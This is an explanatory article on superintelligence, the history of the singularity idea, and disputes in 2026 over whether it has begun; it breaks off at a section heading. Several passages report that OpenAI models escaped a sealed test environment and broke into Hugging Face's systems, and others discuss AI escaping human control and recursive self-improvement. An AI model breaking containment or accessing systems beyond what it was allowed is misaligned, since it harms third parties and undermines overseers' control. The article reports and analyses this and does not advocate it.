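# Superintelligence and the claim that the singularity has begun

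## What superintelligence and singularity mean, and who says the singularity has begun

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect far more capable than people at nearly every kind of mental work. The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which machine-driven progress is too fast for people to predict or control. Both ideas took shape between the 1950s and the 1990s, and for a long time mainly futurists and science-fiction writers discussed them. In 2026, several heads of AI companies said the singularity had begun, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models. Many AI researchers disagree. Some of the disagreement is about facts, such as how much AI research is now done by machines, but much of it is about what "singularity" means.

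### How a company makes a frontier model

The systems behind the claim are mostly large language models, and the most capable current models are usually called "frontier models". Each is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or more adjustable numbers. In training, software gives the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next fragment with the real one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. Further training reinforces behaviour that produces answers people rate highly or a program can verify, such as code that passes its tests.

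Developers need enormous computing power, which the field calls compute, to do all this, to run the finished model for customers, and to try out ideas for the next one. They compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They turn a model into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, and letting it work on a task over many steps.

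The numbers that make up a model normally stay fixed after training. A model in daily use does not rewrite itself or learn anything lasting from its work, apart from notes that software may save for it. "AI improving itself" therefore usually means that a current model writes code, runs experiments and analyses results for the team building the next one. The research and engineering that produces new models is called AI R&D.

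### Where the ideas came from

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, about how technological change kept speeding up and seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. The remark, as Ulam reported it, did not mention intelligent machines. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and has no value at zero.

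The British statistician Irving John Good introduced the ideas of superintelligence and an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though most writers date it to 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design one better than itself, which could then do the same. An "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, he argued, and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

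Good opened his paper by saying that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. He spent about four pages on the machines and their value, and most of the other fifty on memory, meaning and assemblies of brain cells.

The word "unquestionably" is the weak point in the argument, because a machine's ability to design a better machine doesn't guarantee that the next gain will take less time than the last. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, progress can slow even as the designers get better.

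Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list of his own writings, he called a January 1983 opinion piece for the magazine *Omni* his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the text that people now cite, is a talk for a NASA symposium ten years later. In it, Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could come from computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, close links between people and machines, or biological improvement of the human brain.

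Vinge defined the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He argued by analogy with the gap between animals and people. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can run through possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. An intellect above the human level would open a similar gap, and people would have no good way to forecast what happened on the other side. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he wrote, the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed.

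He also separated two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-like mind that runs very fast. "Strong superhumanity" is a better kind of mind, and he illustrated the difference by asking whether a dog's mind, run at high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life, would ever arrive at a human insight. He also described a world in which the singularity never comes. Hardware improvement levels off because people fail to automate the increasingly complex work of hardware design. They end up with very powerful computers that never "wake up", so there is no runaway growth in intelligence, and progress eventually stops.

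The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil brought the term to general readers with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He expected human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of human and machine intelligence, which he calls the singularity, around 2045. He repeated both dates in 2024. Kurzweil gets them by extending present trends past the point when machines become smarter than people. In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, pointed out that this conflicts with older versions of the idea, because Good expected progress to speed up suddenly at that point and Vinge thought forecasts would stop working.

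The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of superintelligence in his 2014 book of that name, as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Both "greatly" and "virtually all" make this a demanding test. A program that beats every human only at chess, or only at proving theorems, does not meet it. Bostrom allowed that a large group of lesser minds might meet it if they worked together well enough.

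### How the terms differ

| Term | Meaning | Kind of thing |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI about as good as people at a wide range of intellectual tasks | A level of ability |
| Superintelligence | An intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains | A higher level of ability |
| Recursive self-improvement (RSI) | AI systems improve the process that produces AI systems, so that gains feed further gains; "full" RSI needs little or no human direction | A process |
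| Intelligence explosion | Each generation of AI builds a better one, at a rising rate | A process that speeds up |
| Singularity | A point after which machine-driven progress is too fast for people to predict or control | A turning point in history |

In the classic story, these come in order. Researchers build AGI. Since it can do whatever human researchers do, it can do AI research, and companies can run many copies of it at high speed. That leads to full RSI, which accelerates into an intelligence explosion and produces a superintelligence. People can then no longer foresee or steer what follows.

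These steps need not happen in that order, and some may not happen at all. A system could become very good at AI research while remaining poor at much else, so RSI would come before AGI. The loop could start and then fade if the difficulty of finding improvements rose fast enough. Human researchers could reach superintelligence slowly, without an explosion. An explosion inside a few laboratories could also leave ordinary life unchanged for years, since firms, courts and hospitals take time to change how they work. "The singularity has begun" can therefore mean that the first step has happened or that the last one has, and evidence for the first supports the last only if each step leads to the next.

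### Who says it has begun

In June 2025, a year before the remark that made headlines, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay on his personal blog: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, and nothing inside it can return. *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025), published in Fortune, explains that "takeoff" is the field's term for the moment when AI begins to improve itself.

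The rest of Altman's essay makes milder claims than its first line. He reported that scientists say they are two or three times more productive with AI, and he expected existing tools to help build better ones. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but conceded that it "isn't the same thing as an AI system completely autonomously updating its own code". He also described other self-reinforcing loops, in which profits from AI pay for more data centres and robots may one day build more robots. He wrote that the singularity "happens bit by bit", along "one smooth curve" that looks vertical when we look ahead and flat when we look back.

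Altman's smooth exponential does not fit the mathematical sense of "singularity". A quantity that grows exponentially, say by a factor of four a year, grows by the same factor every year, so no date on the curve differs in kind from any other. A curve such as 1/(T − t) does have a special date, because it goes to infinity as t approaches T. Vinge would not have minded the mismatch much, since he himself wrote of "an exponential runaway". His test was whether something smarter than people drives the progress, and Altman's own caveat implies that it does not, or not yet.

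Altman dropped the caveat on the podcast *Relentless*, in an episode released on 25 July 2026, saying, "We are now, like, in the singularity. This is the moment." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Altman also recalled talking about superintelligence over lunch with colleagues a decade earlier, when none of them expected to see it themselves. Many people heard the remark in light of OpenAI's disclosure, days before the episode, that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

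Musk had been saying the same for longer. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* traces his current run of claims to January 2026. On 22 July, three days before Altman's episode appeared, he posted "We are in the Singularity", and later that summer he offered some support for the claim: "AI is already superhuman at many things." He made his strongest statement on 22 November, when he wrote "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity." El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) noted that he did not name the model he meant or offer any evidence in the post. Being superhuman at "many things" also falls well short of Bostrom's "virtually all".

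A mathematical proof prompted the November claim. Two days earlier Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had announced that he and Claude, the company's model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Reports of the proof's status differ. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, wrote on 23 November that the work had not been checked. *« La superintelligence arrive »* (2026), from Tesla Mag, a French site with no obvious expertise in number theory, is more specific. It says that Alpöge released some 17.4 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step of a proof, and that several independent checkers had accepted them by 21 November. Both accounts can be true if Giella meant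 checking by human readers. No one, including Alpöge, yet claims to understand the whole argument.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, answered the same news with a post titled "Superintelligence is arriving", which uses a different tense from Musk's. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* sets out his argument. Wang argues that proving the Riemann hypothesis takes more raw intelligence than nearly any other human work, including AI research, so models that can do it are clever enough to automate AI research, and full RSI will soon follow. The argument depends on whether raw intelligence is what AI research lacks. A proof checker can show at once whether a proof is right, but an idea for training a better model usually needs an experiment, and experiments need compute, time and some judgement about which ones are worth running.

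Others have worded their claims more carefully. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, said on 20 May that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity". Shivam's *AI singularity explained*, published in the Indian newspaper Business Standard on 30 July, reports that Hassabis regarded the progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal for the event. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the phrase "the AI exponential". His co-founder Jack Clark told economists and bankers on 17 October, at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok, "The singularity is here." Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) describes the loop he had in mind, in which AI helps scientists make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, and better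 infrastructure supports more capable AI. This loop is looser than Good's because people take part in every stage. Two days later, in his newsletter *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) put the claim more modestly, as "the early stages of the singularity".

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has not declared the singularity, although he often appears in lists of people who have. He said on Lex Fridman's podcast on 23 March that AGI had, in effect, already arrived. He later dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious AI as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* The two statements are consistent, because a person can think that machines have reached roughly the human level and still doubt that runaway progress will follow.

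### What the sceptics deny

Most of the academic critics start from RSI. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, told Business Insider that he did not believe AI had crossed the threshold and doubted that Altman believed it either. Shivam reported that Russell cited Altman's remark from the previous month that AI might do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. This objection is hard to answer on Good's terms, because if Altman expects AI to do a fraction of the research in two years, AI is not running the research now. Altman could reply that he means the start of a process and not its completion, but "singularity" would then lose most of the meaning it had for Good and Vinge.

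Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville made the same point, although he is among the more pessimistic writers on whether people can control advanced AI. He wrote, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." Bostrom sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but he thinks today's systems lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from their work. He compared them to a brilliant recruit for whom it is always the first day at the job. He also said that a person who falls into a large black hole notices nothing when crossing the horizon, and that the singularity might be like this. If so, the fact that life feels normal is only weak evidence against the claim that the singularity has begun, and no evidence for it. An outsider could, at least in principle, check whether AI systems direct their own improvement.

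Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objected to the word "superintelligence" instead. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports his 22 November reply to Musk. LeCun wrote that no car yet drives itself everywhere and in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours and Musk has billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training. Users answered that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and that driverless taxis already carry passengers. LeCun's objection has force against Musk, because superintelligence in Bostrom's sense has to cover virtually all cognitive domains, though it is debatable whether driving is one. It has much less force against Wang, since a system could automate AI research without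 being able to drive.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney reject the comparison between people and machines in their reply to Altman, *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026). In their view there is "no single ladder" that people and machines both climb, because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. If they are right, the question of when machines overtake people has no single answer. But their objection doesn't rule out Good's loop, which needs only machines that are good enough at designing machines.

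Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, made the broadest attack. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he complained that, as far as he knew, nobody making the claim had defined the term, and he then tried several definitions himself. He argued that technology has not escaped human control, because people can still switch the systems off and a person at OpenAI launched the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. He also thought that the merger of people and computers that Kurzweil expects has clearly not happened, that the future has not become impossible to foresee, and that no machine meets Good's definition. Some of his other evidence is weaker. He observed that companies that had boasted of replacing staff with AI were hiring again, but this bears more on the economy than on what happens inside an AI laboratory.

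His complaint about definitions is fair and also applies to the press. Axios defined the singularity as the moment when machines begin accelerating their own evolution. The Week described it as the point when people can no longer keep up with AI improving itself. A reader could reasonably accept that the first has happened and deny that the second has.

Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group set a different condition. He told Fortune that a real singularity would involve AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself, and that the Hugging Face incident showed neither. The writer James Barrat drew the opposite lesson from the incident and sided with Altman, saying that AI had already "slipped from our control". Jackson's condition does not appear in Good's definition. Good described a machine that designs better machines, and he hoped it would be docile. Vinge did expect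 such a machine to be nobody's tool, but he saw this as a consequence of its intelligence, not a condition.

### Whether the claimants' interests matter

Nearly everyone who says the singularity has begun, or is close, sells AI or runs a laboratory that needs investors. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, called Altman "hardly a disinterested observer" but still treated his essay as a serious piece meant to inform and persuade. Investors have put hundreds of millions of dollars into Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up whose whole purpose is self-improving AI. *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that when Wang published his post, the Nasdaq stock index had just lost its entire gain for the year.

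This affects how much the statement alone should persuade a listener, but it doesn't make the claim false. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a claim is true after someone asserts it equal the odds beforehand multiplied by a ratio: how likely the person was to say it if it were true, divided by how likely they were to say it if it were false. If an executive would announce the singularity either way, the ratio is close to one, so the odds barely rise and do not fall. Any argument or measurement that comes with the statement has to be judged separately.

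By the same reasoning, statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight. Examples are Altman's admission that his loop is only "larval" and Anthropic's statement, in an account of its own research that Shivam cites, that its models still fall well short in choosing goals and that RSI "is not inevitable". Wang's case is less clear. He praised a competitor's result while his own company's models trailed, and he urged the industry to leave its "default path", but a warning that a technology may overpower humanity also advertises the technology. Clark raised the issue of his own interest himself, saying he is both a narrator of what is happening in AI and an agent behind it. The critics have interests too; Marcus, for example, has a reputation as a sceptic to maintain.

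## What could count as crossing a threshold

To say that the singularity has begun is to say that the world has crossed a threshold, but people define that threshold differently. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers separated three senses of the word. The loose sense is ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. The very strict sense is that speed and intelligence go to infinity. The sense he considered core is Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not anything becomes infinite. People also use the word for the arrival of superintelligence itself and for a point of no return.

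| Sense | What happens at the threshold | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | Growth follows a law that reaches infinity by a fixed date | Each doubling takes less time than the one before, over many doublings |
| Dynamic | AI's contribution to AI research becomes strong enough to keep progress accelerating by itself | Progress keeps speeding up while human effort and compute stay constant |
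| Capability | One AI system, or many together, exceeds people in virtually all domains | AI beats the best people across a list of domains drawn up in advance |
| Predictive | People can no longer foresee what comes next | Forecasters who used to do well now do no better than guessing |
| Practical | People can no longer turn back, or they reach a level at which they agreed to act | A serious attempt to stop fails, or an agreed test gives the result that calls for action |

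### Growth to infinity, and growth that only looks like it

Chalmers credits the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff with the simplest argument for growth to infinity, and quotes a version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose researchers need two years to double the speed of computers, and AI systems as capable as people then take over the work and run on the computers they design. Their first doubling takes two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the one after that three months. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, never exceeds four years, so infinitely many doublings would fit within that time.

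The laws of physics presumably rule out infinite speed, as Chalmers accepts, so nobody will ever observe it. People could observe doubling times that keep shrinking, but even that would prove little about the future. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad recalls that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve with shrinking doubling times to world population in 1960, and it implied an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites levels off at around 11 billion people by 2100. The choice of measure also matters, because a benchmark score out of 100 cannot go to infinity however capable the tested systems become.

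No date on an exponential curve is special, because the point where the curve seems to take off depends on the scale of the graph. Suppose some ability starts at 1 and doubles every year, reaching 1,024 in year 10. On an ordinary graph that ends in year 10, the line looks flat until about year 6 and then shoots up. If the graph is extended to year 20, the vertical axis has to reach about a million. Year 10, still at 1,024, now sits a thousandth of the way up, in the flat part, and the line seems to take off around year 16. This happens because moving ten years along the curve multiplies every value by 1,024 (2^(t+10) = 1,024 × 2^t), which has the same effect as changing the unit of measurement. On a logarithmic axis, where each step up is a doubling, the curve becomes a straight line with no bend.

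On an exponential curve, "We are on the steep part of the curve" is true at every date, so it can't identify any particular date as a threshold. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, makes this objection in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. Altman describes the same property when he says the curve looks vertical ahead and flat behind, so his description gives no reason to think that his own moment is special. A curve like 1/(T − t) is different because it bends upwards even on a logarithmic axis.

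An exponential can pass a level that matters for some reason other than the shape of the curve. Water rising smoothly behind a dam eventually reaches the top, and that moment matters because of the dam's height. Anyone who claims that AI has crossed a threshold has to say what level it passed and why that level matters.

### Why a gradual process can still have a threshold

Smooth progress can still cross a real threshold. In a nuclear chain reaction, each fission releases neutrons that may cause further fissions, and k is the average number of further fissions it causes. Engineers can raise k gradually, but a small increase that takes it past 1 turns a reaction that would die out into one that runs away. Over a thousand generations, a reaction shrinks to about 0.004% of its original size at k = 0.99 and grows about 21,000-fold at k = 1.01.

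Below k = 1, a reaction can still amplify neutrons from an outside source. Each chain the source starts produces 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) fissions, which comes to ten when k is 0.9. Similarly, AI tools might make an AI laboratory's researchers ten times as productive even though progress would fade if people stopped supplying ideas and direction. A large productivity gain may therefore suggest that the loop is getting stronger, but it doesn't show that the loop has become self-sustaining. The analogy isn't exact, because a chain reaction with a constant k above 1 grows exponentially, whereas an intelligence explosion needs the growth rate itself to rise. Whether it does depends partly on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

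John von Neumann, whose remark about an "essential singularity" Ulam recorded, had a similar idea about machines that build other machines. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) quotes his view that there is a "critical size" below which machines can build only simpler ones. Above that size, they can build machines more complex than themselves, and the process "can become explosive".

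Zhang and colleagues propose a similar threshold for language models, the ability to form and use an adequate description of the thing being improved, and judge that current models fall short of it. Models that revise their own answers tend to stop improving after a few rounds, and models trained on the output of earlier models can get worse. This is fair evidence that a model with no outside check cannot keep improving itself. It is weaker evidence about a company whose models write training code and test the results, because that loop includes far more than one model. The threshold is also a hypothesis based on analogy. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that no single measure of a model's complexity exists, so nobody can yet say how close a system is.

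### Exceeding people, and surprising them

To test the capability threshold, someone has to list the domains, choose which people to compare the system with, and decide how many failures "virtually all" allows. Chalmers sets the bar at a system as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten tasks for AGI, an easier target. According to Live Science, these include writing Oscar-quality screenplays, drafting legal briefs without inventing cases, and making Nobel-level discoveries.

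Other people can check a list like this. But AI will probably pass the items at different times, and nothing special need happen when it passes the last one. When "superintelligence" arrives therefore depends partly on who wrote the list, although a system far above people on every item would meet any sensible version.

The predictive threshold is just as blurred. People have never been able to foresee technology a century ahead, and they can usually still foresee it a week ahead. *The event horizon is near*, a short blog post, points out that a person falling towards a black hole's horizon always sees it further down. If the limit of foresight behaves like this, it moves forward with the forecaster and nobody ever reaches it. Claiming that the threshold has been crossed would then have to mean that the distance to the limit has shrunk, say from ten years to one. Researchers could test this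 by collecting dated forecasts and checking whether good forecasters now see less far ahead than they used to.

A few surprises would not establish that a threshold had been crossed. Vinge expected the triggering event to surprise even the researchers involved, but surprises can also have ordinary causes. For example, Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that OpenAI's models got out and reached Hugging Face because nobody had sealed the test environment properly.

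### Points of no return

People have passed a point of no return if they seriously try to stop or reverse AI development and cannot. A successful pause would show that they have not, at least for the systems it covers. Robert Szczerba, a technology executive quoted in The Week, sees rapid progress but no evidence of a runaway cycle beyond human control. Marcus says that people could shut the systems off and that they don't mainly because of greed. His remark shows that "cannot" is ambiguous. If every off switch works but no company or government would ever use one, turning back is technically possible but perhaps not politically possible.

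This difficulty doesn't arise when people agree on a level at which they should act, as in AI companies' safety policies. Like a speed limit, the agreed level doesn't mark a physical change, but everyone knows in advance where it is and what should happen when it is crossed.

Becoming superintelligent and becoming unstoppable are also separate events. Hendrik Luuk's *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) sets different thresholds for an AI system's intelligence, knowledge, control over the world and competence to cause a catastrophe. A very intelligent system may still have to run slow experiments to learn what it needs, or lack permission to act on what it knows.

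Luuk simulated an ideal searcher that always tests the most promising idea. It finished in about 9 units of time when each test took one unit, and in 902 when each test took a hundred. This result follows largely from his assumption that intelligence affects which test an agent picks but not how long the test takes. A more intelligent agent might design a quicker test. His separation of the thresholds doesn't depend on the simulation, because intelligence alone doesn't give a system access to a laboratory or a bank account.

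### What would count as evidence of a crossing nobody notices

In Bostrom's comparison with a black hole, the horizon is a point of no return that a traveller can cross without noticing. The comparison becomes a problem if people treat every absence of evidence as what a hidden crossing would look like, because then no observation could count against the claim that the singularity has begun.

A traveller crossing a black hole's horizon cannot feel it but can calculate where it is from properties such as the black hole's mass. A better approach for AI would similarly be to measure whatever might make a return impossible. This would include how much research would continue if people stopped contributing, whether people can still check the work, whether operators can shut a system down and go back to an older one, and whether the businesses that depend on it would survive. A trial pause would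 answer some of these questions directly.

Outsiders would have trouble getting most of these measurements. Benjamin Rosman, who runs an AI institute at the University of the Witwatersrand, told the South African news site TechCentral that people are unlikely to recognise a clear threshold when it arrives, and that at first much of the evidence will be held inside companies. Seth thinks people will be able to identify a singularity only in hindsight. If so, it is too early to confidently announce or deny that one has begun.

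Comparing a change in AI to falling into a black hole assumes that the change is irreversible. General relativity guarantees that nothing leaves a black hole, but no known law prevents people from reversing a change in AI, so anyone who uses the comparison has to argue separately for irreversibility.

### Chalmers's argument for an explosion

Chalmers offers the most careful argument that one threshold leads to another. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for superintelligence. His premises are:

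1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++ before too long. Each step of his argument holds only "absent defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. He thinks lack of motivation or active prevention is the most likely reason for the intelligence explosion not to happen. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so a reader could accept the whole argument and still reject every announcement in 2026 that the singularity has begun.

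He gives two arguments for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it faster.

The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Some methods of producing intelligence are hard to improve. Chalmers gives the example of human reproduction, since having better sex would not produce genius babies. Machine learning is easier to improve, because researchers can use a better learning algorithm or train for longer.

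The third premise is Good's argument. It assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than its designer, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gains halve each time, to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He replies that small differences in design ability among people already seem to make large differences to what they design, and gives the example of Alan Turing, who helped to create the computer when an average person would have created nothing of importance.

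Thorstad grants that machines may approach human intelligence, but he disputes this step. He objects that the Turing example covers a single moment at the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that gains will continue over many generations. He also argues that the example confuses intelligence with the ability to design computers, since some of Turing's contemporaries were surely more intelligent than he was and could not have designed one.

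Thorstad then gives reasons to expect a slowdown. Good ideas become harder to find. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s, and research on computer chips became about eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. A single bottleneck can also hold up a process. If nine-tenths of the work in an algorithm becomes instantaneous and the last tenth doesn't change, the algorithm runs only ten times faster. In his earlier working paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022), he adds that Bostrom's model of growth to infinity works only if improvement gets easier as intelligence rises, which is the opposite of what happened with chips.

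One of Thorstad's arguments is weaker than it looks. He cites findings that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in tasks such as chess, Go and weather prediction. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a 400-point advantage means odds of ten to one. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, so progress can look linear or exponential depending on which is plotted. Chalmers admits that his argument has the same weakness, because it can fail if intelligence is measured on a logarithmic scale.

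He gets around this by dropping the word "intelligence". The argument needs only some ability that improves itself, such as programming, and other abilities that rise with it. This version also avoids Riemer and Peter's objection that people and machines can't be ranked on a single scale. It leaves a different gap, since AI might become vastly better at programming without becoming much better at science or politics.

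The evidence that ideas get harder to find is stronger, but it shows only that an explosion would have to end eventually. One could still start, because AI systems that do research can also multiply, and their numbers might grow faster than the difficulty of finding ideas. *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply by Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author to critics such as Thorstad, defends a weak and a strong version of the hypothesis. Davidson and his co-author consider the weak version much easier to support and nearly as worrying for safety. According to the abstract of a talk called *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but it is credible that self-improvement could bring dangerous changes in a short time.

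I think the concession in this reply is right. A short burst requires the gains to hold up for only a few generations, so evidence from one stretch of the curve can support it. But that evidence has to come from the present stretch, so Turing's career can't provide it. Thorstad claims only that the defenders have not met their burden of proof, not that an explosion is impossible.

### How people can agree on the facts and disagree about the singularity

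TechCentral asked Rosman and Steven Boykey Sidley, a partner at Bridge Capital, whether the singularity had arrived. Both named recursive self-improvement as the test. Sidley said Claude would design and write the next Claude, with human oversight "only at the edges", and that the singularity had therefore started. Rosman would not confidently say that it had. He thought it would be an important step if AI began to materially speed up the creation of better AI, but he did not say this had happened.

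Sidley and Rosman seem to want different proof, although TechCentral presents them as agreeing on what would count. Sidley counts the start of the loop, and he relies partly on a model that does not exist yet. Rosman asks for improvement so rapid that people find progress difficult to predict, understand or control. Both could read the same laboratory records and still disagree.

Fortune (2026) found a similar gap between Altman's and Kurzweil's views. It says Kurzweil expects an unmistakable break after which nobody can predict progress, but that description fits Vinge better than Kurzweil, whose own forecasts show smooth progress. In Altman's version, the change begins while people remain in control and life seems normal, so he can treat each new ability as another sign of it.

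To find out whether a dispute about the singularity is only about the word, both sides can describe their views without using it. Each would say whether growth is heading for infinity, whether AI self-improvement would keep accelerating without more human help, whether AI exceeds people in virtually all domains, whether forecasts have stopped working, and whether anyone could still stop the process. If all five answers match, the two sides disagree only about vocabulary. An experiment might settle a disagreement about self-improvement.

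In his reply to 26 commentaries on his article *The Singularity*, Chalmers defines a singularity as a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence, as each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. By this definition, if AI systems improve one another for three years and then stall well short of superintelligence, no singularity had begun. Two people who accept the definition and agree about everything that has happened so far can therefore still disagree about whether the singularity has started, because they expect different things to happen next.

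## Where AI systems outperform humans and where they do not

What AI systems can do now determines whether a superintelligence exists, but the claim that the singularity has begun also depends on what happens next. In 2026, AI systems helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and beat professional canvassers at raising donations. How close such results come to Bostrom's definition depends on which people the systems beat, under what conditions, and whether the same system did all of it.

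### What a comparison with humans has to specify

The average adult, a working professional and the best person in the world are very different standards for judging AI. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026) quotes Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, who rates frontier models in his field as at least as good as "a solid and indefatigable PhD student". Such a student is far better at mathematics than the average adult but not as good as Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Yet Gowers says that GPT-5.6 Pro twice solved, at its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* uses the best humans in nearly all cognitive domains as the standard for superintelligence.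 Bostrom's wording leaves open which humans he means.

A comparison of AI systems with humans should also hold time and cost equal, or at least state both. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which OpenAI published in August, presents ten results that each settled a long-standing open problem or made substantial progress on one. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's estimate that finding the solutions took about $2,000 of computing at its usual prices. No university could hire a mathematician to solve ten such problems for that amount. But OpenAI selected the ten, and people worked with the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts. A full comparison would include the cost of that labour and of any attempts at problems the model failed to solve.

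A system's success rate also matters, but it matters less when someone or something can recognise a right answer. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. If software can check the answers and discard the wrong ones, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Without such a check, the user gets an average of 99 wrong answers for every right one and can't tell which is which. Automatic checking is one reason AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics and programming.

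Finally, the task must be new to the system, because a model may remember a problem from its training data. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, sets new problems every year. The Indian Express' *When machines do math* (2026) gives the AI systems' scores. In 2024, two specialised Google DeepMind programs earned 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal. In 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Think, which worked in ordinary language, earned 35 points and a gold medal under contest conditions, and the organisers graded its answers. Several models reportedly scored a perfect 42 in 2026, but the organisers did not certify those results.

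New research problems are harder to grade. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians set ten of them in a challenge called First Proof, whose rules barred any mathematical help from people. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Some entries from other participants seemed to come from week-long conversations between a person and a model. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, asked how anyone could judge which parts of the work were the model's.

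### One AI for every task, or some AI for each task

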